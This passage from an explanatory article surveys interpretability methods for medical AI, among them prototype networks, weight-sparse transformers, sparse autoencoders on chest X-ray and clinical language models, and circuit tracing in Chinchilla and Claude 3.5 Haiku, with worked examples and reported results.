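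The explanation is guaranteed to match the model's reasoning, as Barnett and colleagues say, but only from the prototypes onward. The earlier layers, from VGG-16, determine which patches count as similar, and nobody can read their roughly 15 million parameters. Two patches might match because both contain spikes or because both have the same grainy texture, and a doctor can't tell which by looking at them side by side. To find out, someone would have to edit out the spikes and see whether the similarity falls.

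### What readability costs in accuracy

The two medical studies both compared their readable models with opaque ones on the same patients. All the figures are AUCs.

| Task | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia (46 inputs) | 0.858 | 0.849, boosted trees |
| Return to hospital (3,956 inputs) | 0.783 | 0.784, boosted trees |
| Margin of a breast mass | 0.951 | 0.947, VGG-16 |
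| Cancer in a breast mass | 0.84 | 0.87, VGG-16 |

On patient records, the additive models lost essentially no accuracy, as Rudin would predict. The pneumonia row has no neural network, but Caruana and colleagues mention that the old networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which puts the networks level with the additive model.

The mammography results are much less certain. The prototype network named the right margin type for 83% of only 78 test images. For cancer, it scored 0.03 lower than VGG-16 on 75 images, but its 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 0.94, so the gap could easily be chance. (Radiologists, who had more information, reached 0.91.)

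If the gap is real, a plausible cause is that VGG-16 can use anything in the picture, including the density of the breast tissue, which is related to the patient's age, while the prototype network can use only the margin. Some of the information the prototype network can't use may be a shortcut and some may be medically useful, and the AUC doesn't distinguish them. The cancer probability also matters less than it seems, because doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of cancer. A radiologist can agree or disagree with a description of the margin.

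Both studies used opaque models that are small by current standards, so they don't show whether a readable image model could perform as well as a foundation model. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024) extends the design with prototypes at several scales, so that the network can match fine details of the margin as well as larger areas.

### Language models with most connections removed

Concepts and prototypes need a fixed task and labelled examples, and a general language model has neither. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to simplify the network's connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each layer's weight matrices and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron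 has less opportunity to take part in many unrelated computations.

The researchers then looked for circuits, the connected parts of a network that carry out one behaviour. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task with every other component fixed at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code equally well.

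One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. Several layers later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and cause a mistake. When they tested this on the complete model, it made the mistake, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. This is the best evidence in the paper that a circuit describes what the model does, because the researchers used the circuit to predict an error that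 nobody had seen.

Sparsity makes the models worse at predicting code. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes it both more capable and easier to understand, but Gao and colleagues say that going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability "remains a challenge". A model of that size would have a few times as many weights as the chest X-ray classifier and around a hundredth as many as the smaller MedGemma. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems.

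The researchers suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and looking for patterns that also occur in larger models. They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to write the other type. This worked in a four-layer model, and they call the results preliminary. OpenAI acknowledges in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that large parts of even the sparse models remain uninterpreted.

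### Are the circuits really there?

Gao and colleagues warn that freezing components at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness. A 2026 replication on small models trained on children's stories shows why. It mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but it also ran the same kind of search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". The search found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time with about 30 components, compared with about ten for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Since training gave the model no reason to learn the nonsense rule, the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

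The circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. In a sentence like "When Peter was at the shop, Rita urged", the next word should be "him". The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by outputting the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. Many of the circuits apparently did this, and failed almost every time when both names had the same gender. The complete model was right in 81% of those cases, so it can't have been relying on this rule.

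The replication mostly set the removed components to zero, whereas OpenAI replaced them with their averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may also have made them less faithful. The replication's results count against the search method more than against sparse training. They also don't affect the bracket experiment, which used the complete model. A medical developer who relied on such a circuit would need tests of that kind, on patients unlike those used to find it.

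Another approach skips the search and tests whether single weights have a role that people can describe. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) does this for sparse models and for dense ones, including one with 70 million parameters. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports a similar comparison, in which a language model writes a short description of when a weight matters and the researchers check it on text that wasn't used to write it. The descriptions passed for 17 to 35% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, compared with 5 to 9% in the dense ones. Even in the better sparse model, about two-thirds of the nonzero weights had no description that passed.

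## How are concepts found inside a medical model?

Most medical models have already been trained with all their connections in place, so it is too late to use OpenAI's method of building a model sparsely. Researchers can still record a finished model's activations and search them for medical concepts. Searching single neurons, each of which contributes one number to a layer's activations, mostly fails because the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping sets of neurons to represent them.

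### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the network has to represent three findings on a chest X-ray: a pacemaker, fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) and an enlarged heart. It can give each finding a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activation across both neurons:

| Finding | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 1 | 0 |
| Effusion | −0.5 | 0.87 |
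| Enlarged heart | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither neuron represents a single finding. Neuron 1 is at −0.5 for both an effusion and an enlarged heart, so its value alone can't distinguish them.

We can read a finding back by multiplying each neuron's activation by the finding's value for that neuron and adding the results. An X-ray with only an effusion has the activations (−0.5, 0.87). The total for effusion is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and the totals for the other two findings are both −0.5. Setting negative totals to zero leaves only the effusion.

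The overlap causes errors when findings occur together. The activations for a pacemaker and an effusion add up to (0.5, 0.87), so each finding reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three findings are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once. This is usually true, since one X-ray shows only a few of the many possible findings. Real layers also have hundreds or thousands of neurons, which leaves room for many directions that barely overlap.

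The same activations can come from more than one combination of concepts. For example, the activations (1, 0) could mean a pacemaker alone, or a pacemaker at strength 2 with an effusion and an enlarged heart, each at strength 1. Recovering the concepts therefore requires choosing one combination, usually the one with the fewest concepts.

### A wider layer with few active features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to find such readings. Nobody gives it a table of directions. Researchers run many X-rays or notes through the medical model and record the activations $x$ of one layer, without changing the model. The autoencoder's encoder turns each recording into a much longer list of numbers:

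$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Its decoder then tries to rebuild the recording from that list:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $h$ belongs to one feature. (In this kind of work a feature is a direction inside the network, not an input such as age.) Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$, like a row of the table above, and $h_i$ is how strongly the feature is active. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

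$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i h_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, such a wide layer could copy its input in countless ways, most of them meaningless. In the example, reading (1, 0) as a pacemaker alone gives a penalty of $\lambda$. The reading with three findings reconstructs the activations equally well but gives a penalty of $4\lambda$.

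The sparsity penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If a feature's true strength is 1 and the autoencoder gives it strength $a$, the loss is $(1-a)^2+\lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = 1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the estimated strength is 0.9. Abdulaal and colleagues avoid most of this error by splitting the encoder into one part that determines which features are active and another that estimates their strength, and penalizing only the first.

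A simpler remedy is the TopK autoencoder, which has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the $k$ strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. The BatchTopK variant keeps $k$ features per input on average, so a complicated scan can use more than a simple one. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each feature and treats the feature as inactive below it.

Developers still have to choose $k$, and a bad choice can make the method miss most of the features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with $k$ at 20 but only 23.4% with $k$ at 50. Nobody has a list of the true features for a medical model, so its developers can't check their choice of $k$ this way.

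### From a numbered feature to a name

A trained autoencoder's features are numbered but unnamed. To name one, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. When there are thousands of features, they usually have a language model do this. They can then test the name by asking a language model to use it to pick out which inputs in a mixed set activate the feature. Half of the inputs do, so guessing would be right about half the time.

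A feature's name depends on which inputs the researchers collected. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, began with public labels for features of Gemma 2, a family of open-weight language models from Google. One feature was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital discharge summaries it often fired on heart-valve replacements and tube changes. Another, labelled as a highway feature, responded to words such as "bypass", and its new label, based on clinical text, concerned dialysis and blood flow. The old labels weren't exactly wrong, but a hospital that relied on them to audit the model would have misread the results.

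### Changing a feature

A good name shows when a feature is active. It doesn't show whether the model uses the feature, and for that researchers change it. To move feature $i$ from strength $h_i$ to $h_i'$, they edit the model's activations along the feature's direction $d_i$:

$$x' = x + (h_i' - h_i)\,d_i$$

The researchers then run the rest of the model from $x'$ and compare the output with the original. In the small example, (0.5, 0.87) stood for a pacemaker and an effusion. Subtracting the effusion's direction leaves (1, 0), the pacemaker alone. If the model's report still mentions an effusion after this edit, that information must have come from somewhere else.

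Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that the formula edits $x$ instead of replacing it with the autoencoder's reconstruction because a reconstruction also drops whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, and that loss could itself change the output. Even a clean edit can mislead, and they describe a case from work by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed the answer through a route the model had not been using. An edit can also miss a feature the model really uses, because removing it may change nothing if the model carries the same information along several routes.

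A large effect doesn't show that the autoencoder is good, either. *Beyond Label Attention* (2024) studied software that assigns medical codes to clinical text. The researchers began with autoencoders that they later judged to be "ill-trained" and full of irrelevant features, but removing those features still changed the software's performance a great deal.

### Features in X-rays, scans and tissue

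Abdulaal and colleagues built a report-writing system, SAE-Rad, out of features. They started with Rad-DINO, a radiology image encoder that sums up an X-ray in 768 numbers, and trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features on 239,931 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote a description of each feature, based on radiologists' reports on the X-rays that activated it most. For a new X-ray, the same language model turned the descriptions of the active features into a report.

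SAE-Rad's reports scored 34.3 for getting 14 common findings right, compared with 22.5 for CheXagent, a model trained on 1.1 million scans, and 41.6 for MAIRA-2, the best system at the time. On a measure that checks each sentence against the radiologist's report, SAE-Rad and CheXagent both scored about 37, and MAIRA-2 scored 50.4. Copying the report of the most similar training image scored 30. A radiologist who reviewed 30 reports found significant errors in SAE-Rad's about half as often as in the others', but the sample was small and had only one reader.

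The researchers also edited features and had an image generator draw the result. In the two cases they show, a pacemaker and an enlarged heart appeared or disappeared as intended, which is decent evidence that those two features were named correctly.

The claim that the system is "verifiably faithful" to the image encoder goes too far. Each sentence starts from an active feature, but it also depends on a description that a language model wrote from other patients' reports. Radiologists don't mention the metal marker that identifies the hospital, so a feature that responds to the marker would get the name of whatever disease its X-rays have in common. The procedure could therefore label the pneumonia classifier's worst shortcut "pneumonia".

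*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) named features from the images themselves. Its autoencoder has 8,192 features and reads the 512 numbers that MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and reports, computes for each image. The autoencoder was trained on about 200,000 X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. It reproduced 98% of the variation in MedCLIP's numbers with roughly 16 features active per image, although 30% of the features never activated.

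They first checked whether concepts add up as they do in the two-neuron example, which the whole approach assumes. They pasted two X-rays into opposite corners of a blank picture and compared MedCLIP's activations for the picture with a weighted sum of its activations for each X-ray alone. The picture's activations and the weighted sum pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.97 out of 1. However, two chests side by side are an easier case than two diseases in one chest.

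The autoencoder's features were slightly more specific than MedCLIP's own neurons. Renzulli and colleagues measured how widely the correlations of each feature and neuron were spread over 14 diagnostic labels, on a scale from 0 (a single label) to 3.81 (all labels equally). The average was 2.25 for the features and 2.38 for the neurons. They then used MedGemma to generate names and test them. For the features, 21 different names had an accuracy above 70%, compared with two for the neurons. The autoencoder had 16 times as many candidates, which inflates its count, but its distribution of scores was also better.

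Four of the 21 names describe fluid around the right lung, with small variations. Several others combine findings, such as "pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" (fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart). Feature 283's name describes a severe right-sided pneumothorax "and multiple lines/tubes in place", the combination that made CheXNet's caption doubtful. If a diagnosis depended on that feature, it would still be unclear whether the model had relied on the pneumothorax or the tubes.

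Checking remains a problem even with much larger datasets. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used 909,873 images cut from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. They trained sparse autoencoders on two foundation models, BiomedParse, which is made for biomedical images, and the general-purpose DINOv3. With just ten features, an anatomy classifier kept 87.8% of the AUC it had with all of BiomedParse's activations. For DINOv3, it kept 82.4%. These percentages make the results look better than they are, because guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and would already keep 55%.

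To name the features, the researchers took the 100 most specific ones from each model. One copy of MedGemma 27B described each feature, and another tried to pick the right description out of five. It succeeded for 83 features from DINOv3, a general model, and 70 from BiomedParse, a medical one, where guessing would give about 20. But the wrong descriptions came from features chosen at random, so a vague description of the right body part could often be enough to identify the correct answer. The scans also show normal anatomy, and the features capture things like the scan type, viewing plane and organ, so the study doesn't show whether features for disease would be as clear.

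In pathology, autoencoders are attractive because foundation models encode which hospital prepared the slide, and a developer could remove that information if it had its own feature. Le and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a pathology foundation model in 2024. Renzulli and colleagues, who appear to be describing that study, say it found features for specific cell types that were more robust to confounding factors. *EXPOSE* (2026) also uses autoencoders to look for representations of tissue that remain stable across sources. Renzulli and colleagues mention another application, in which features revealed biases in the data behind melanoma detectors.

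### An autoencoder that reads only medicine

Google has published Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders for its Gemma models. Google trained them on general text, and an autoencoder with a fixed number of features will use most of them for what is common in its training data. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tested whether training on medical text alone would produce better medical features. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and varied the number of features from 16,384 to just over a million.

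With the same number of active features, the medical autoencoders explained 15 to 20% more of the variation in the activations than Gemma Scope's did. Their published examples are also more useful to a doctor. They include features for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and the hair cells of the inner ear, while the Gemma Scope examples include features for the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an".

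The naming test doesn't register this difference. "Infectious mononucleosis" scored 1.00 and "often" scored 0.98, because it is easy to predict when a feature for "often" will fire. A high score means that the name is accurate, and an accurate name can be worthless. (O'Neill and colleagues also write that editing the medical features gives more precise control over the model, but the main text of the paper has no figures for this.)

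Most of the training text was medical entrance exam questions, which are tidier than clinical notes. A feature that captures mononucleosis in an exam question may behave differently in a note full of abbreviations.

### Why MedGemma changes its answer

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used features to investigate a fault in medical models that answer questions about images, which is that they sometimes change their answer when somebody rewords the question. For example, a model might say no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and yes to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?", although both questions mean the same thing. The researchers collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from Boston, Spain and Vietnam, with 92,856 rewordings, and found that nine models changed their answers in 3 to 37% of cases.

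The researchers then selected 158 clear cases from MedGemma 4B and used an autoencoder with 16,384 features to compare the model's activations for the two wordings halfway through the network. Feature 3818 stood out, with an activation of 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?". Its activation was 342 for one question containing the word "evidence" and 68 for a more casual question containing the same word, so it wasn't just detecting individual words. They conclude that the feature tracks how formal the question is, and that a formal question makes the model more reluctant to say yes.

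To test this, they removed the change in feature 3818 from the reworded question and changed nothing else. On average, this moved the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" 45% of the way back to its original value. In 23 of the 158 cases, the answer also returned to the original. The feature is therefore only part of the cause. Four other features had effects of a similar kind.

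| MedGemma 4B on chest X-ray questions | Changed answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 always off | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Question put into a fixed form | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Turning off a random feature, which is the right comparison, had no effect. But rewriting every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" (third row) achieved two thirds of the improvement without access to the model's internals. Finding the feature also gives a reason for the fault, which a developer could look for in other models.

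The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma gives more consistent answers than the smaller version, but some of that consistency seems to come from relying less on the X-ray. On questions about whether a finding was present, the larger model changed its answer 9.4% of the time, against 18.2% for the smaller one. When the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank grey image, the larger model gave the same answer as before 85% of the time, against 66.4% for the smaller one.

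The paper describes its autoencoder inconsistently. The text says that MedGemma 4B is built on Gemma 2 and that the autoencoder was trained on Gemma 2, but the settings list names a file called gemma-scope-2-4b-it and a model with 34 layers. Gemma 2 has no 4-billion-parameter version, while MedGemma 4B, which Google built from Gemma 3, has 34 layers. The "2" in the file name is almost certainly the edition of Gemma Scope, which would mean the autoencoder was trained on Gemma 3. If so, the description is wrong but the results stand. Either way, the autoencoder learned from the general model rather than MedGemma, so it may lack features that the medical training added.

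### Race in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace looked for representations of a patient's race in Gemma 2, again in the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They ran discharge summaries from Black and white patients through each model and trained a simple classifier to predict race from the features. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race, but the most predictive feature had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

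The feature fired on "African American", as expected, and on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also fired on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration, which nobody had asked about. This is the best argument for autoencoders in medicine, because most tests for shortcuts require somebody to suspect the cue beforehand, whereas here researchers could find the cues in the list of inputs that activated the feature.

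The researchers next asked the models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent, and raised the feature artificially. The share of patients given a "yes" rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Raising a feature for white patients changed it by −1 and 9 points. The models' written reasons never mentioned race. (The prompt did require them to state the patient's race before answering, so part of the effect may have come through the words they had just written.)

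Switching off the feature worked well on an artificial task. When asked to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and switching off the feature lowered it to 46%.

Switching off features connected with race hardly worked on more realistic tasks. The researchers gave the models real clinical notes or pain-treatment scenarios in two versions that differed only in the patient's stated race, and the models tended toward different answers for each version. Switching off all seven or nine race features changed the balance between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. It didn't affect the racial difference in three of five tests and affected it only slightly in the other two. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tests but overcorrected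 in the fifth.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in a real note, race is spread over many features that also carry clinical information. An auditor would then have to decide whether each clinical feature was acting as a proxy for race. More generally, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend that people who already know what to look for first try a classifier trained directly on the model's activations, or an edit along a direction found without an autoencoder. In one comparison of methods for controlling which language a model writes in, the direct method scored 84.5 and the autoencoder 42.3, though the two used different layers. Autoencoders are more useful when people don't yet know which concepts to look for.

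### How large are the models in these studies?

The medical models that researchers have examined this way are small compared with the largest language models. For the image encoders, the table gives the number of activations the autoencoder receives per image.

| Model | Size | Most features in an autoencoder | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 512 activations | 8,192 | Renzulli and colleagues |
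| Rad-DINO | 768 activations | 98,304 | Abdulaal and colleagues |
| DINOv3 | 1,024 activations | 8,192 | Wesp and colleagues |
| BiomedParse | 1,536 activations | 8,192 | Wesp and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 billion parameters | 65,536 | O'Neill and colleagues |
| MedGemma 4B | 4 billion parameters | 16,384 | Sadanandan and Behzadan |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion parameters | 1,048,576 | O'Neill and colleagues |
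| A very large language model | 1,000 billion parameters | | for comparison |

A model with a trillion parameters has 250 times as many as MedGemma 4B and about 110 times as many as Gemma 2 9B. Ahsan and Wallace also found similar associations with race in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, which is still only a fiftieth of a trillion. There are other studies, such as one from 2025 in which Bouzid and colleagues applied an autoencoder to a language model for radiology.

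Size only partly explains the gap, since researchers outside medicine have trained autoencoders on models as large as GPT-4. Access also matters, because outsiders can't record the activations of a model that a company keeps private, while Gemma models come with autoencoders that a hospital team can download. This is probably why three of the studies here use Gemma or a model built from it.

### Weaknesses at every size

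Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which runs that differed only in their random starting point produced substantially different sets of features. A finding about "feature 3818" is therefore a finding about one particular autoencoder. Sadanandan and Behzadan expect that another run would contain a feature with the same role under a different number. That is plausible, and training a second autoencoder would test it.

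A concept can also split into several features. One run may have a single feature for pleural effusion, while a larger run may have separate features for the left and right sides, for large and small amounts of fluid, and so on. In a more troublesome form of splitting, called absorption, a specific feature activates in place of the general one. The general effusion feature is then zero on those X-rays, and an auditor who checks it could wrongly conclude that the model missed the effusion.

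Autoencoders also merge separate concepts into one feature, and the loss formula favors this. Suppose that fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that both are present at strength 1. Two separate features add a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature that points midway between them can rebuild the same activations at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which adds a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. If the two findings often occur together, merging them reduces the penalty, whether or not the model treats them as one thing. TopK also favors merging, because a merged feature uses one place instead of two.

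Abdulaal and colleagues varied the number of features and generated the best reports with 49,152, and worse ones with half or twice as many. They suspect that a smaller set combines different findings into single features, while a larger set makes distinctions that radiologists' reports don't describe in enough detail for anyone to name.

Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, argue that doctors will label the same feature differently. In their hypothetical example, a feature activates on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", and one doctor labels it a heart attack while another labels it unstable angina. They recommend keeping all the labels, reporting how much the doctors agree, and having a senior colleague decide only the cases that remain unclear.

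Researchers could settle some of these disagreements by testing the model instead of taking a vote. A heart attack raises troponin and unstable angina doesn't, so they could run notes with normal and raised troponin through the model and check which ones activate the feature. If both do, neither label is right, and the feature probably responds to any workup for chest pain. None of the imaging studies above had doctors label the features. In two of them, MedGemma both generated the labels and evaluated them.

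The most serious problem is that features can score well even when the network is untrained. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe experiments by Heap and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on language models with randomised parameters. In several settings, the overall scores for how well the features could be explained were similar to those for the real models. This can happen because even a random network turns the same word into the same numbers each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that fires on "pneumothorax", and a language model can name it correctly, although the name describes only the input and not anything the network learned.

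Wesp and colleagues included this control for one of their two models, by training autoencoders on a BiomedParse with random parameters. The best of these reproduced 91.5% of the variation in the activations, close to the 94.1% for the trained model. A classifier using the random network's features did much worse than one using the trained model's, with an AUC of at most 0.65. The scores for how specific the features are overlapped. Depending on the settings, they ran from 0.04 to 0.20 for the random network and from 0.04 to 0.39 for the trained one, so a badly chosen autoencoder on the trained network could score no better than one on the random network. Wesp and colleagues left the random network out of the naming test, which 70 of BiomedParse's 100 features had passed. Without a random-network result to compare, it is hard to know how many of the 70 reflect what BiomedParse learned and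 how many reflect that a CT scan of the abdomen looks different from an MRI of the head.

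## Why are large models harder to explain than small ones?

To explain how a model gets from "30 weeks pregnant" in the question to a diagnosis in the answer, researchers have to do more than name its features well. They also have to work out which parts of the network feed which others, and the number of possible connections grows faster than the network does. Apart from size, part of the difficulty comes from how designers arrange a model's attention heads and from companies keeping their models closed.

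### Swapping one activation between two sentences

The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 117 million parameters. Given "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the circuit the model uses to make this kind of choice.

The method, activation patching, needs a second sentence with a different right answer, such as the same one with "Mary gave" instead of "John gave". A researcher runs the model on both sentences and records the activations. She then reruns the first sentence, but replaces one attention head's activation with its activation from the second, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. If the output moves towards "John", that head carries information the model uses to choose the name.

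To put a number on the move, let $D$ be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John":

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{first}}}{D_{\text{second}}-D_{\text{first}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 3 for the first sentence and −3 for the second. If swapping one head lowers $D$ from 3 to 1, the effect is −2 divided by −6, or one third of the way from the first answer to the second. The same test on "no sign of pneumothorax" and "clear sign of pneumothorax" could find the heads that carry the word "no".

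In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) describes three kinds of head in the GPT-2 circuit. Name mover heads copy a name to the end of the sentence, and inhibition heads keep them from copying the name that appears twice. The third kind, backup name movers, can take over when researchers disable the name movers, so patching a head can understate its importance.

### From 9,504 pairs to 12.9 million

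Patching a head shows that it matters, but not which other heads use its output. For that, a researcher patches a single connection. The input $x$ to any component is the sum of what all earlier components have produced, so she can change only what head B receives from head A:

$$x' = x - A_{\text{first}} + A_{\text{second}}$$

Everything else that A feeds stays as it was.

An attention head can pass its output only to heads in later layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 66 pairs of layers with 144 pairs of heads in each. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from Google DeepMind, has 80 layers of 64 heads, which gives 3,160 pairs of layers with 4,096 pairs of heads in each.

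| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 70 billion | 600 times |
| Attention heads | 144 | 5,120 | 36 times |
| Pairs of heads in different layers | 9,504 | 12,943,360 | 1,360 times |

Each test also requires running the model, and running Chinchilla takes roughly 600 times as much computation as running GPT-2 small. Testing every pair in Chinchilla would therefore take about 800,000 times as much computation.

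The table also treats each head as one unit, although a head does something different at every token. In a clinical note of 1,000 tokens, a head's output at one token can affect later heads at that token or any token after it, which raises Chinchilla's count to about 6.5 trillion. Researchers don't test all these connections. They start at the output, find the few components that affect it most and work backwards, so how much they can explain depends on how far back they get.

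### How Chinchilla picks a letter

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* They chose multiple-choice exam questions, a format that developers also use to test medical models. Smaller versions of Chinchilla can't do the task. When the answer had to be a letter from A to D, the version with 7 billion parameters was right 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the full model was right 68% of the time. One reason why explaining small models isn't enough is that they may not contain the mechanism we want to explain.

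The first step was cheaper than patching. A transformer's final scores are a sum of contributions from all its components, which a single run of the model provides:

$$\text{scores} = \frac{1}{r}\,W_U\sum_{\ell=1}^{80}\Big(m_\ell+\sum_{i=1}^{64}h_\ell^i\Big)$$

Here $h_\ell^i$ is the output of head $i$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. The matrix $W_U$ turns these outputs into a score for every token, and $r$ is a scaling factor. Lieberum and colleagues could therefore calculate how much each of the 5,200 components raised the score of the correct letter.

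Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. To check them, the researchers replaced the activations of all 45 with those from another question whose answer had a different letter, and the model then mostly chose that letter. In this sense, the tools worked on a model 600 times the size of GPT-2 small.

Understanding what the 45 components do was harder. The most interesting are the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. The researchers could compress each query and key, which these heads use for matching, to three numbers without hurting the heads' performance. They guessed that the three numbers represent a position in a list, so that a head would match "the second item" to B.

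Lieberum and colleagues tested this guess by changing the prompt. The compressed heads still worked when they changed the punctuation between the answers or deleted the introduction. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. So the heads use something like "second item in a list" along with something specific to the letter B, and the researchers call their results mixed.

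They also deliberately left out how the model knew which answer was right. If the question were about chest pain, their analysis would explain how Chinchilla turns "pulmonary embolism" into the letter C, but not why it chose pulmonary embolism, which is what a doctor would want to know.

### A pregnant patient in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Two years later, Anthropic researchers traced part of how a model reached a diagnosis. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), uses features as its units instead of whole attention heads.

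The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts the outputs of the model's MLPs from the activations it receives, rather than reconstructing those activations. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model made of features that people can try to name.

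The replacement is a rough copy of the original model. On a test set that left out the easiest cases, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original half the time. So for each prompt, the researchers freeze the attention weights at the original model's values and add back the transcoder's errors as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output for that prompt.

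With attention frozen, the total input to feature $t$ is a simple sum over the earlier features:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active feature $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. (Error nodes and the words of the prompt add terms of the same kind.) In an invented example, a pregnancy feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 adds 2 to the total for pre-eclampsia, and a blood-pressure feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.4 adds 0.8. An attribution graph draws each of these contributions as an arrow. Since there can be millions of arrows even for a short prompt, software removes the least influential ones, and people then group similar features by hand.

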